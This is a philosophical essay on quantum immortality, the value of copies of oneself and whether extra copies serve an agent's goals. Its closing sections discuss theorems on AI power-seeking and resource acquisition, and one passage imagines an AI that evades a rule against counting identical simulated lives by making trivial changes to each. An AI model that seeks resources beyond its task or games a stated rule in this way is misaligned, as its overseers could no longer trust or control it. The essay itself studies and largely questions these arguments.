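In *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a lecture given in 2001 and published posthumously in 2004, David Lewis reasoned that people who count only surviving branches should expect to live through everything, including every accident and extreme old age. He didn't find this comforting. Many ways of surviving a disaster leave the survivor badly hurt. Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, describes the prospect as living forever in an increasingly damaged state that barely sustains life. According to Papineau,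 Lewis thought this gave people reason to wish such theories false, but not to believe them false.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. In each decade, a healthy person has a 50% chance of staying healthy, a 25% chance of surviving with a lasting injury and a 25% chance of dying. An injured person has a 50% chance of surviving the decade, still injured. After two decades, injured and healthy survivors have equal measure. After twenty decades, the injured have ten times as much. By then only about one part in 95,000 of the original measure is left, so a person who weighs all branches by measure can almost disregard the injured survivors. They still matter to a person who averages over survivors, because they make up ten elevenths of everything she counts.

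Whether survivors should mostly expect to be injured depends on how often injured people go on living, which is a question about medicine and accidents. If an injured person has only a one-in-four chance of living through the decade, for example, the injured never make up more than half of the survivors, however long the process continues.

Aranyosi bases his more reassuring conclusion on facts of this sort, and Turchin quotes three of his reasons. First, the branching that matters to a person happens just before she would lose consciousness, which is earlier than the moment of death, so she should expect to find that the car missed her rather than that she survived being hit. Second, a damaged brain is less able to suffer. Third, people who emerge from a coma tend to have amnesia, so they may experience one brief moment of painful awareness rather than an eternity of it.

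Aranyosi's reasons are strongest for brain injuries. Turchin points out that cancer, depression and full-body paralysis can last a long time and leave a person fully conscious. So even on Aranyosi's account, survivors can be miserable for long periods.

Ignoring the empty worlds also makes small risks of injury much more important. Suppose Bob has a one in a million chance of winning, and a one in a million chance that the arrangement goes wrong and leaves him alive but crippled. Half of the Bobs who wake up will be crippled, even though the risk of injury would ordinarily be negligible. So even an agent who cares only about survivors' experience has a strong reason to stay out of danger.

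She may also want copies. If ten elevenths of her surviving measure is injured, enough healthy duplicates would reduce the injured share to a half. Turchin recommends cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, for a similar reason. He thinks it increases the share of good futures among those a person survives to see. But this agent wants copies because they are healthy, so duplicating everyone, injured and healthy alike, would not help her, because the shares would stay the same.

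### A preference about empty worlds

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the worlds where Bob never wakes up are as real as the ones where he is rich, and they contain his friends and his unpaid bills. If he ignores those worlds when deciding, he does so because of what he wants, not because quantum mechanics requires it. Asking whether he believes in quantum immortality confuses a question about physics, which he may have answered correctly, with a question about his preferences.

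Papineau describes one version of the theory in which physics would settle the matter. Some philosophers have suggested that the future divides into definite branches only because minds experience it in definite ways. If so, there might be no branches without an experiencing mind for an agent to leave out. But Papineau notes that most versions don't make branches depend on minds. Even on this one, other people's minds could presumably sustain a branch in which Bob was dead. Papineau adds that a theory would not be very reassuring if it gave people reason to avoid the box but implied no danger in the destruction of all sentient life.

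If branches can exist without minds, defenders of the preference need another reason for ignoring the branches without them. One suggestion is that only experiences have value, so a world without them is neither good nor bad. Papineau answers that if a future is good because it contains his experiences, a future without them is worse, and expected utility requires only that outcomes can be compared. He adds that if outcomes without experience could be ignored, people who believe in a single world should also ignore the risk of death, which they don't do.

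O'Brien agrees that this would be a poor reason for the view, but thinks there are better ones. With many worlds there is always a later self somewhere, whereas with a single world there may be none, so with many worlds it makes sense to ask what that later self will experience. On this understanding, Bob discards the empty branches rather than scoring them as zero, since they have no bearing on his question. O'Brien compares him to someone who wonders what sort of home she could provide if she had a child. Where she would live if she remained childless is irrelevant, so she leaves it out rather than counting it as zero.

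The comparison shows that Bob's question makes sense, but not that he should base his decision on the answer. A woman deciding whether to have a child also thinks about her life without one, which is highly relevant to her decision. Similarly, Bob can ask what survivors of the game will experience, but whether to play depends on whether he minds there being fewer of them. If he truly doesn't mind, no fact about branches will change his decision.

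Few people seem to have this preference, even among those who find the reasoning attractive. Many would refuse Bob's game because their family would grieve, a good reason that is probably enough for nearly everyone. A variant of the game tests whether it is their only reason. In every world where Bob's ticket loses, the whole Earth is painlessly destroyed while he sleeps. Nobody is left there to mourn, and wherever Bob wakes up, he is rich and his family is well. Someone who objected only to the grief of others should now be happy to play. Almost everyone would be more horrified than before, which suggests that they want there to be worlds with people in them, even worlds they won't be there to see.

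### What many-worlds theorists would have to give up

According to 80,000 Hours' *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*, the philosopher David Wallace holds that accepting many worlds mostly shouldn't change how people act. Carroll and Papineau think that a believer in many worlds should fear death as much as anyone else. O'Brien argues that they can hold this view only if they accept an unwelcome consequence.

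O'Brien is arguing against theorists who accept the quantum state of the universe and very little else. They don't believe in souls, in hidden facts about which later person is really you, or in facts about value beyond the physical ones. O'Brien's main examples are Carroll and Wallace. O'Brien thinks these theorists would have to add something of that kind to show that ignoring the empty branches is irrational.

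They might say that Anna is already on one particular branch before the experiment, without knowing which. She would then have a real chance of being on the branch where she dies. David Lewis's theory of personal identity allows this, because it says there were two people all along, exactly alike until they diverged, rather than one person who splits. But if two people are alike in every observable respect, something unobservable must make them different people, and Carroll explicitly rejects any such essence. He follows Derek Parfit, who holds that continuity of memory and character matters, not identity.

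Alternatively, they might stipulate that rational agents must care about all future branches. O'Brien thinks this claim about what people ought to value would fit poorly with a theory whose main attraction is how little it assumes. Wallace has derived the rule of weighing branches by measure from axioms about rational choice. In O'Brien's view, the derivation doesn't help, because it starts from a list of possible rewards, and the dispute is about whether non-existence belongs on that list. O'Brien adds that Wallace doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument.

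Anyone who denies that surviving a long series of such experiments would be evidence for many worlds faces a further problem. O'Brien draws on *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (Papineau 2004), which defends the many-worlds account of probability against Lewis. He takes from it the argument that a survivor learns not only that somebody survived but that *she* did, which is no likelier with many worlds than with one. O'Brien compares this to a well-known objection to the idea that the existence of many universes explains why the laws of physics permit life. The objection is that other universes don't make it any likelier that *this* one permits life. O'Brien argues that the two arguments either both succeed or both fail, and that Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all shown sympathy for the many-universes explanation.

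Wallace does not seem to need a new axiom. One of his existing axioms is that a rational agent's preferences should be consistent over time. O'Brien doubts that it applies to experiments people may not survive, since most of the later selves are dead and have no preferences. But when Anna tosses her coin, both later selves are alive at the time of choosing. The one on the heads branch prefers A and the one on the tails branch has nothing to choose, but the night before, Anna prefers B. These preferences are inconsistent over time, so Wallace can object to them without any special rule about death. The defender would have to give up the axiom, which is possible but weakens the defender's position.

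Carroll can also say only that he dislikes the prospect of oblivion on any branch, without trying to prove anyone irrational. O'Brien allows for this but tries to show with a story that people wouldn't keep up the attitude. Decades from now, nearly all the world's energy comes from a new kind of fusion reactor. Physicists then discover that the reactors should trigger the instant destruction of everything within minutes, and that this has been true for more than twenty years. They conclude that many worlds is true and that everyone alive is on one of the rare surviving branches. People are terrified at first, but they can't stay terrified for decades in a world that looks perfectly safe. Shutting down the reactors at once would bring famine and war, so the reactors keep running, and a new generation grows up unconcerned.

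O'Brien's prediction about how people would feel is plausible, but the story concerns people who already depend on the reactors and have only ever seen themselves survive. The lottery in which the whole Earth shares Bob's fate has the same structure, with a great benefit on a few branches and nothing at all on the rest. In that case, people are choosing whether to begin. They might refuse to build the reactors even if they would learn to live with them once built.

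### One good continuer on each branch

Anna can be indifferent to extra copies while still counting the empty worlds. Expected utility theory lets her assign any value to a whole outcome. Suppose she scores each branch by the average experience of her continuers there, gives zero to a branch that has none, and weights the branches by measure. If a good day is worth 8, her overall score is 8 whether every branch has one healthy Anna or ten. If she survives on only half of the measure, the score falls to 4, again regardless of how many copies each surviving branch has.

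This Anna fears death as much as anyone else, and she values Bob's altered game at 100 dollars. She also satisfies the independence axiom, so the salesman can't sell her a commitment. She still has no use for a second copy on a branch where she is sure of one good continuer, except as insurance for later. The objections to averaging over survivors therefore don't apply to her, and she is as much a counterexample to the maximising claim as David Lewis was. A defender of the claim has to find something wrong with scoring ten good days the same as one. Mallah would say that she has left out the value of nine people's lives.

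## A third view: each copy's existence counts in itself

On Mallah's view, what matters is the total amount of consciousness, and each copy adds to it. Ten Annas who each have a good day are ten times as good as one, even if the copies achieve nothing for her goals and she never experiences their days as her own. If Anna values ten such days no more than one, she leaves out nine women who, on this view, count as much as any other nine people.

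He writes this as a sum over all branches and everyone on them:

total value = sum of m × q

Here m is the measure of a person's consciousness on a branch, and q is how much the chooser values that person's quality of life, per unit of measure. Ten Annas with days worth 8 each total 80, compared with 8 for a single Anna. When Anna averaged over survivors, she refused a tenth copy with a toothache, because a day worth only 3 would lower the average. Under Mallah's sum she would accept that copy, because it raises the total from 72 to 75.

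Adding a copy lowers the sum, though, if its life is worse than nothing, and crowding can lower it too. In Mallah's own example, doubling the Earth's population might cut the time the planet stays habitable to a quarter. The total would then fall by half, even if nobody's quality of life suffered. The sum can also be higher for many poor lives than for a few good ones, since a hundred Annas with days worth 0.9 total 90, while ten with days worth 8 total 80. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, notes that Parfit, who named the general form of this result the Repugnant Conclusion, was himself troubled by it.

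### Half the planets

Mallah starts his argument with a very large universe without quantum mechanics. Suppose 1,024 planets each have an Anna, and the Annas are alike in everything except location. Each Anna takes part in an experiment that kills half of them because of slight differences in the equipment, leaving 512. Nobody would tell the Annas beforehand that the experiment was safe just because many of them would survive. Mallah thinks nobody should call quantum suicide safe for that reason either, because it also removes half of what existed before.

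Someone might object that each Anna on the planets is a separate woman with her own life to lose, whereas a person about to branch is one person with several later selves. Mallah replies that keeping track of one particular body can't be so important. If a transporter beam like the one in *Star Trek* made a man vanish and a copy of him appear elsewhere, the man would have nothing to fear. People's atoms change over a lifetime anyway. He suggests that we could do without lasting persons and speak only of "observer-moments", meaning conscious observers at a single time, and still say that there are half as many of them as before.

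The transporter case doesn't fully support Mallah's view, however. One man goes in and one comes out, so the number of people stays the same, and Mallah needs a case in which it falls. David Lewis used a very similar machine to conclude that one survivor is enough.

He finds one by imagining slower deaths. If some of the Annas take several minutes to die, there are two groups during that time, the unharmed and the dying, and the experiment was obviously a bad idea. Afterwards, the survivors have gained nothing, since no consciousness passes to them from the dead. If the deaths are instantaneous, the survivors are physically the same as in the slow case, so the final situation is no better. Mallah concludes that the instant version, like the slow one, is bad because it leaves less consciousness than there was before.

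An agent who cares only about experience can resist the last step by saying that the slow version was bad because of the minutes of dying, which the instant version leaves out. Mallah establishes that the deaths don't benefit the survivors. But the claim that 512 Annas are worse than 1,024, apart from any pain or fear, is a value judgement, which the comparison elicits but doesn't prove. Most people make that judgement about the planets.

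### Measure and effective probability

In Mallah's view, people go wrong about quantum suicide because they confuse measure with what he calls effective probability:

effective probability of an outcome = measure of people seeing it ÷ total measure of people

For example, a quantum device lights a red, a green or a blue lamp, each with measure 1/3. If Anna survives whatever happens, each colour has an effective probability of 1/3. If she doesn't survive on the blue branch, the total measure of the branches where she exists falls to 2/3, and the effective probability of red becomes 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2. Red now seems more likely only because the total is smaller. The measure of Anna's copies that see red is still 1/3.

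The effective probability of having survived is always one, because only survivors are around to be counted. On the planets, it is one after the first round, when 512 Annas remain, and still one after the tenth, when only one Anna remains. Normally a person's total measure stays constant and effective probability and measure move together, so it is easy to use one in place of the other. Mallah adds that even a survivor with good evidence for many worlds would halve her measure by trying again.

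Anyone who treats the effective probability as an amount of consciousness would have to believe that the survivors' consciousness increases when people die on other branches. Mallah suspects that Paul Tappenden, who had replied to Papineau's article about the cat, assumed something like this. But events on one branch don't physically affect the others, so it is hard to see how a death on one could make anyone on another more conscious. Mallah also imagines a man who lived in the distant past, and exact copies of him who evolve much later on a million planets. If a person's total consciousness could never change, each of the million would have only a millionth of the first man's consciousness.

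This seems decisive against anyone who thinks consciousness moves to the surviving branches. But it doesn't refute Bob if he averages over survivors simply because that average is what he cares about. He can accept all of Mallah's figures and still divide by the total measure.

### A final good

Mallah concedes that no utility function is correct or incorrect, and that everything depends on what the person deciding wants. In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), he says only that more conscious life is "generally considered desirable".

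So on his view copies are good in themselves, as people are, whereas the maximising claim needs them to be good as a means to other goals. Someone who agrees with him has a strong reason to keep existing copies alive and some reason to make more, but these reasons come from a final goal that other agents may not have. Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning games. If it gives no weight to the conscious life it could create, it makes no mistake about chess or about copies. One could argue that it ought to care, but that would be a moral claim, which Mallah doesn't make.

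He does claim that nearly everyone already shares this value. As a test, he asks people whether they would rather die or extend their lives by reliving exactly the same moments. He reports that he has debated many advocates of quantum suicide, and that all of them turned out to want more measure and hadn't expected to lose any.

These were informal discussions and Mallah interpreted the answers himself, but the question is a good one. Someone who would choose to relive the same moments wants more experience even when it contains nothing new. If she wants that experience later, she needs to explain why she wouldn't want it at the same time, in a second copy. The answers are harder to interpret because the alternative is death, and some people would accept almost anything to postpone dying. Anyone who sees no point in reliving the same moments is also being consistent, and Mallah has no reply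 to them.

His view also differs from the maximising claim in that his sum covers everyone, including animals, and gives Anna's copies no special place. Nine strangers with equally good lives would add as much as nine duplicates. If Anna accepted his view, and the electricity for her machine could instead keep ten strangers alive in a hospital, she should send it to the hospital. She could place final value on copies of herself in particular, as some people want a large family of their own. But Mallah appeals to the common wish for "the most good for the most people", which gives her no reason to prefer her copies to other people.

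### Caring about every branch

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, also holds that an agent should not ignore any branch containing a later self, but her argument does not involve adding up consciousness. She asks how someone who believes in many worlds can make decisions when every outcome is certain to occur. She proposes that a rational agent cares about all her future branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes, which she calls their weights.

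Her argument starts from Parfit's view that caring about one's future is only caring about later people with the right links of memory, character and causation. If there will be two such people, the same concern extends to both. Someone who faces an ordinary risk considers several possible successors because she doesn't know which of them will exist, while someone about to branch considers several because all of them will.

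In Greaves's example, a person who hates olives is deciding whether to sign a form. If she signs, her successor on one branch gets chocolate and her successor on the other has to eat olives. If she doesn't, neither gets anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the chocolate branch has weight 2/3, signing is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so she should sign. If the weights are reversed, signing is worth −1/3, so she shouldn't. She knows what will happen in either case, and she decides by how much she cares about each successor.

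Greaves rejects the idea that it would be fairer to care equally about each branch, because there is no definite number of branches. A slight change in how physicists divide up the quantum state can greatly change the number while hardly affecting the total weight of the branches with a given outcome. She suggests thinking instead of "how much successor" sees each outcome.

Greaves warns against saying that heavier branches contain more copies, but Mallah says almost exactly that in his 2008 paper. He holds that heavier branches contain more consciousness, which he treats as containing more people, and that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few.

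This difference affects what Anna should do with her machine. She would use Greaves's weights to divide her concern among branches, and they add up to one however many Annas wake on each. Greaves herself points out that Parfit's idea doesn't directly determine how to choose between acts that would produce different numbers of successors. An Anna who cares by weight and gives an empty branch a value of zero would refuse to risk her life in Bob's lottery, but she could consistently leave the machine switched off. She would want the nine duplicates only if she also accepted Mallah's premise.

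Greaves thinks that a believer in many worlds is irrational if he doesn't care about branches in proportion to their weight, though logic alone doesn't force him to. Someone who refuses will tend to die out on the heavy branches, but he can consistently say that he doesn't mind. In her view, caring by weight is simply part of what rationality is for a believer in many worlds, just as concern for one's continuers is what self-interest is. She supports this by pointing out how hard it is to find a workable alternative.

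Mallah is less impressed by the lack of alternatives. He mentions a toy rule of David Albert's, which multiplies each branch's squared amplitude by the body mass of the observer there. Nobody would live by this rule, but it doesn't require counting branches, so the impossibility of counting them doesn't rule it out. Mallah thinks a believer in many worlds needs a positive reason to prefer good outcomes on branches with large squared amplitudes, and that the number of people there would provide one.

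### Preferences over the whole set

Both views assign a value to what happens on each branch and add up the results. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, asks why an agent's preferences should take this form. If all the branches are real, she can have preferences about the whole set. A rule for adding the values by weight is already one such preference, and decision theory can't require it, just as it can't require her to like chocolate.

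Price compares the choice to leaving money to one's children. A parent can leave 1,000 dollars to each of seven children, or 1,100 to six of them and 1,000 to the seventh. The second option gives 600 dollars more in total and leaves no child worse off. Many people would still think it worse because it is unfair. Similarly, an agent might want her later selves to be treated fairly, or want none of them to fall below a certain level, even if this lowers the weighted sum.

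In Price's main example, a shark bites off his right leg, and a hospital offers to replace it with a mirror-image copy of his left one. He is glad to accept a small risk that something will go wrong. Then he learns that the surgeons will make a mirror-image copy of his whole body, with a right leg and no left one, and take that leg for him. A man with his memories will wake up in another ward with no legs, and the staff will show him the consent form that "he" signed. Price is now much less happy about the operation. It doesn't help to tell him that he will certainly be the one with the legs, or that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight.

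Mallah's sum gives the opposite result. If life is worth 10 with two legs, 8 with one and 5 with none, refusing the operation gives 8 and accepting it gives 10 + 5 = 15. Most of the gain comes from the twin's existence, so he counts as a benefit rather than a victim. The total would still be higher with the operation if his life were slightly worse than no life at all, at −1, since 10 − 1 is more than 8. Some people may accept this result when the twin's life is good, but it is much harder to accept when he would rather not have existed.

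Price also doubts that low weight is a good reason to care less about someone. People who take an ordinary risk can disregard the unlucky version of themselves because he probably won't exist. On the many-worlds view he does exist, and his pain is real however low his branch's weight. Greaves suggested in a 2007 panel discussion that branching differs from dividing goods between people because all the recipients are oneself. Price replies that the only self who matters to a decision is the one making it, and that she may care about her successors however she likes.

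Price seems right that no principle of rationality requires the weighted sum. But then rationality also permits preferences that he might find less attractive. His own options include accepting fewer later selves in exchange for better lives, as in quantum suicide. Similarly, someone who gives priority to her worst-off successor would prefer one comfortable Anna to nine comfortable Annas and one miserable one. So his argument weakens the case for making copies as well as the case for weighting branches.

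### The quantum grenade

Roko's post *MWI, copies and probability* argues that believers in many worlds must value copies, even if they think they don't. Roko had polled readers of the online forum LessWrong about extra copies of themselves that they would never interact with. Most saw little value in them, and a reader called Sly put the value at zero.

Roko then imagines someone throwing a grenade at Sly. A quantum event controls the detonator. On half the measure the grenade kills Sly instantly, and on the other half it gives him 100 dollars. The surviving Sly has lost only a copy with whom he could never interact. If such copies are worth nothing to him, he should thank the thrower and ask for another grenade. Roko thinks that if Sly would rather press charges for attempted murder, he must value the copy.

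One reader objected that an ordinary random grenade would make Sly just as angry. If there were only one world and one Sly, and the grenade happened not to go off, no copy would have died, but he would still press charges. Another reader replied that if ordinary physics had already settled the result, the grenade could never have killed him. But an attempted murderer is guilty because, as far as he knew, his victim might have died, and that is true in both cases. So the objection seems sound, because Sly's anger shows only that he doesn't want people to endanger his life, which nobody doubted.

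Wei Dai, who took part in the discussion, put the problem more carefully. Many people value extra copies on other quantum branches, don't value extra copies that are merely elsewhere in space and not too far away, and think they ought to value both kinds alike. These views conflict, so they have to give up one. If they stop valuing extra copies on other branches, they are led to quantum immortality. If they start valuing the extra copies elsewhere in space, they arrive at Roko's position. If they stop thinking they ought to value both kinds alike, their values might look arbitrary, although Wei Dai allows that human values may be complicated enough for this not to matter much.

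Giving up the third intuition looks like by far the best choice, and it needn't be arbitrary. The surviving Sly is a continuer of the man who sees the grenade coming, as the other Sly would have been if he had lived, but a twin on another planet isn't. The Anna who scores each branch by the average experience of her continuers there accepts the first two intuitions, and her rule is quite simple. She would refuse the grenade and pay nothing for a twin on another planet. If many worlds is true, there will be a dead Sly and a richer one, but it doesn't follow that Sly should want additional Slys.

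### The same life twice

Kent's thought experiment separates the value of a life from the value of repeating it. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and about to die of a disease that has not damaged their brains. Engineers have just enough time to scan them and let them live on as software in a simulated world. We assume that the software is conscious and that the lives are good ones. The computers are sealed off, so nothing that happens inside them affects the outside world. The engineers can either simulate N different people once each or simulate Alice's life N times, identical in every detail.

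If each life has value V and values add up, both plans are worth N × V. Scanning one brain is cheaper than scanning N, so the engineers should run Alice N times and let the others die. Kent finds this hard to accept and distinguishes two ways of rejecting it. "Replication inferiority" is the view that repeating Alice's life is worth less than running a new one, and "replication futility" is the view that repeating it is worth nothing.

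One might argue that the repeats are futile because they give Alice nothing she didn't already have. A bolder argument is that there is only one set of experiences, however many machines produce it. Kent points out that it isn't clear how to count the runs. If we imagine dividing every wire in a computer lengthwise, we could describe the one machine as several running in parallel. This is awkward for Mallah, because adding up consciousness requires knowing how much of it there is.

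The case for inferiority has to rest on something other than diminishing returns. Oranges become less welcome as they accumulate, but nobody outside meets the Alices, and no Alice remembers the others. Kent relies partly on fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice N lives and Bob none. He also says he would be glad of an extra year of life as software, but his gratitude for exact repeats of that year would be "at best muted". He finds a similar attitude in Parfit, who thought that dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival. Kent observes that Parfit noticed division would double the years to be lived but never explained why this should count for so little.

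Mallah has a good objection to futility in the large universe. If that universe contains an exact duplicate of every life, futility implies that rescuing a child from a river adds nothing of value, because the same child lives the same life elsewhere. Hardly anyone would accept this. Inferiority has the same problem if the value of each further repeat shrinks towards zero, since there may already be a great many repeats.

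He also argues that the number of copies must matter, because otherwise a typical observer would probably be a brain formed by chance. Such brains are more varied than evolved ones, although there are far fewer copies of each. This is a reason to count copies when working out what one is likely to observe, but one can accept it and still deny that each copy adds value.

Anna's duplicates are not exact repeats, because their experiences differ from the first morning onward. Kent argues that a tiny difference can't matter much. If a second run of Alice's life is worthless, making one dot in her field of vision briefly the wrong shade doesn't make it as valuable as a new life. He imagines an artificial intelligence with instructions to create as many simulated lives as possible. It would find the life that is easiest to run and run it everywhere. If its designers told it not to count identical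 lives, it would make trivial changes to each one. So anyone who discounts exact copies should also discount near copies, and the discount should shrink as the lives become more different. On this view, ten Annas who live for only a week add little more value than one would. If they live for forty years, with different work and families, they add nearly as much as ten strangers would.

Whether Turchin's merging argument works also depends on which of these ways of counting we choose. He answers the complaint that survivors have less measure by arguing that a mind that forgets becomes simpler, so it matches more of the minds that exist and could regain the measure it lost. The last Anna of the 1,024 could then make up for ten halvings by forgetting ten bits. On Mallah's view she could not, because forgetting doesn't bring the other 1,023 back to life. When the two women in Turchin's example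 forget the colour of a cup, Mallah still counts two women's worth of consciousness. If they then live identical lives, a believer in futility has to say that the value of their future has halved. So the absurd advice to lose one's memory to gain measure follows only from Turchin's way of counting.

The answer to the puzzle about random choices that divide a person among ten later lives also depends on how one counts. By Mallah's accounting, the person loses nothing in the split. For Greaves, "ten" isn't even a definite number, and the person's concern is spread over the whole weight. Someone who thinks that variety makes lives more valuable might even count the split as a gain, because the same total measure now contains ten different lives where it might have contained one.

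## Whether every goal about the world is served by more copies

Suppose Anna wants only for the world to go a certain way, regardless of what she will experience or the value of her copies' lives. The influence argument is strongest for goals of this kind, but another copy would not help achieve many of them and would hinder a few.

### Goals that copies don't help

Extra copies can't help Anna if her goal is about the past. If she hopes that her last letter reached her grandmother in time, ten Annas can't change whether it did any more than one can. Extra copies are just as useless if the goal is impossible. Ten mathematicians looking for the largest prime number will fail as surely as one would because, as Euclid proved, there is no largest prime. But people are seldom certain that a goal is impossible, and in many ambitious projects a tiny chance of success still gives extra copies a tiny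 value.

Copies can also arrive too late to meet a deadline. Anna's copies wake tomorrow morning, so they can't help with a barn fire tonight. A faster machine would help only with long jobs. If it takes 20 minutes to make any number of copies, and Anna can't work while it runs, two Annas will finish an hour's work in 50 minutes and ten will finish it in 26. But a job that takes her 15 minutes alone gets done sooner if she doesn't use the machine, however many copies it can make.

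Some jobs need only one person. Sharadin mentions wanting to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, which is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. A second Anna would help about as little as a second dollar. A defender can reply that the first Anna might trip on the way, but, as with the seventh backup copy, that is a reason to want another only if making it takes almost no resources.

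Goals about quantity are a bigger problem for the claim. Sharadin's example is a person who wants to be middle-class, which a vast fortune would prevent. Similarly, Anna might want no two people in the world to be alike, and a single duplicate would defeat that wish. Or she might want humans to leave as few traces as possible on an island she loves. Ten Annas might help pick up litter for an afternoon, but she wouldn't want ten of them living there.

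These goals are counterexamples even to the modest thesis that one more copy never hurts. Adding "other things equal" doesn't save the thesis, because the goals are about the number of people.

An agent's goal can also be its own shutdown. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed building artificial agents with this as their only final goal. A world-directed version of the goal would be that no program like the agent is running anywhere. Each copy would then be one more program to switch off. The agent might make a helper to reach the switch, but the helper would have to stop too, so the best number of survivors is zero.

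Extra copies don't help with deadlines or one-person jobs, which make up much of ordinary life. A defender therefore can't dismiss every counterexample as a curiosity, even if few people want the world to contain no duplicates. The defender could make the weaker claim that copies help with most of the goals an agent might have, which is roughly what researchers have tried to establish formally for resources and power in work on instrumental goals. But even when copies help with a goal, having as many as possible is rarely best for it.

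### The best number of copies

Suppose a task is worth 1 if anyone completes it and nothing otherwise. Each copy has an independent 0.5 chance of completing it and costs 0.05. With N copies, the net value is

1 − 0.5^N − 0.05N.

| Number of copies | Chance of success | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.15 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.20 | 0.7375 |
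| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.25 | 0.71875 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.499 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 1.00 | about 0 |

Anna does best to make four copies. The fourth raises the chance of success by 0.0625, which is slightly more than enough to justify making it, but a fifth would raise it by only 0.03125, which is too little. Twenty copies would make success practically certain, but Anna would do just as well to make none and abandon the task.

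Lowering the cost of each copy raises the best number of copies only slowly. The best number is nine at a cost of 0.001 each, and nineteen at a cost of one millionth, which is 1/50,000 of the cost in the table.

Assuming independence also overstates the value of extra copies. They start with the same knowledge and habits, so if one can't solve a problem, the others may well fail too. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that no Anna can do the task, and that otherwise each copy succeeds with probability 0.625. A single copy still has a 0.5 chance of success, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, but at the original price the best number of copies falls to three. For many tasks Anna would do better to hire people who think differently from her.

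In general, let B(N) be the total benefit of N copies and C(N) their total cost. One more copy is worth making if

B(N + 1) − B(N) > C(N + 1) − C(N),

and more copies are always better only if this holds for every N. If each copy costs at least c, and no number of them can ever bring a benefit greater than M, then more than M/c copies can't pay for themselves. In the example that limit is 1/0.05 = 20, and the best number lies well below it. So any goal with a ceiling on its value has a largest sensible number of copies, unless copies cost nothing or their cost shrinks towards nothing.

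A benefit that grows without limit isn't enough to justify maximising either. If every doubling of the number of copies adds 1 to the benefit and each copy has a downside of 0.05, Anna should stop at 29. The maximising claim holds only if every further copy adds more benefit than downside, however many there already are. Omohundro's chess robot meets this condition if good opponents never run out, but most human projects fall far short of it.

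Copies use matter, energy and space that could serve the goal in other ways, so a claim limited to copies that use no resources would not apply to real ones.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask when an agent will take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region and which resources to use there, and some actions require particular resources. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and tries to maximise the sum. In the model, resources are never harmful because they can only add to the actions available.

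The main idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point yields more. Making solar panels is like this, since they use up energy at first and later repay it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates three theorems about such plans:

1. If an agent is indifferent to a region, adding a cheap lunch there to a best overall plan leaves it a best plan, provided the two are compatible.
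2. If the proceeds would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without drawing on that region, every best plan takes something from it.
3. If the agent does care about the region, but its state can never make a difference of more than c, the same is true when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is a 1, a 0 or an X. Changing a 1 to an X yields one unit of energy, and using a unit changes a 0 to a 1. The agent values 1s, but more in some regions than in others. Suppose a 1 is worth 2 at home and 1 abroad, and there are three 0s at home and three 1s abroad. If the agent does nothing, the total value is 3. If it changes the three 1s abroad to Xs and uses the energy to change the three 0s at home to 1s, the total is 6.

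This model doesn't include copying, because a single agent already acts in every region at once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't treat copies as a resource, but we can extend the model to do so. The theorems then suggest that an agent will be willing to make a copy that returns at least the resources it uses, but will be sure to make one only if the copy makes a better final state possible. This is a reason to make useful copies, but not copies that have no effect on the outcome.

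Treating copies as a resource also leaves out goals about how many copies there are. In the model, utility depends only on the states of the regions, and the agent's resources aren't part of any region's state, so no agent can object to having more of them. But real copies have to live somewhere, and that can change the state of a region the agent cares about. If Anna wants her island left alone, she has a reason to refuse copies that would live there, unless they do enough good elsewhere.

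Thorstad finds the theorems plausible but not very surprising. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning because he cares little for their welfare. He mainly objects that the argument fails to distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that certain things would help with most goals, that most agents will therefore pursue them, and that agents will pursue them far enough to cause a catastrophe. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

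Thorstad adds that the conclusions depend on how much weight the agent gives each region, which the model does not specify. If designers gave the region where humans live a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. He also doubts that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity would be too simple to consider moral reasons against doing so.

Thorstad's distinction also applies to copies, though he doesn't discuss them. Anna may have many uses for nine copies of herself and still prefer a quiet house, so showing that copies are useful doesn't show that she should make them.

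### More copies than what?

Sharadin's question about what it means to promote a goal leads to a similar gap. If it means making success more likely, we need to know what to compare an action with. Sharadin imagines Artie, who is applying for a job. He will get it if he emails the head of the department or the dean, and lose it if he emails the president of the college. If he doesn't email the head, he will email the dean. So emailing the head guarantees him the job, but he would be just as certain to get it if he didn't email the head.

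Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if

P(success | the one) > P(success | the other).

Writing to the head rather than the president promotes Artie's goal, but writing to the head rather than the dean doesn't. The same distinction applies to Bostrom's argument. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but many goals, like the stick of gum, are just as likely to succeed with moderate resources as with extreme ones. Sharadin thinks it would be alarming only if acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones promoted almost any goal, because agents will seldom have to choose between extreme resources and none.

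The same question exposes a weakness in the case for copies, although Sharadin doesn't draw this conclusion. The claim that more copies help sounds much less convincing when Anna already has four copies and is thinking of making a million than when the alternative is having no survivors.

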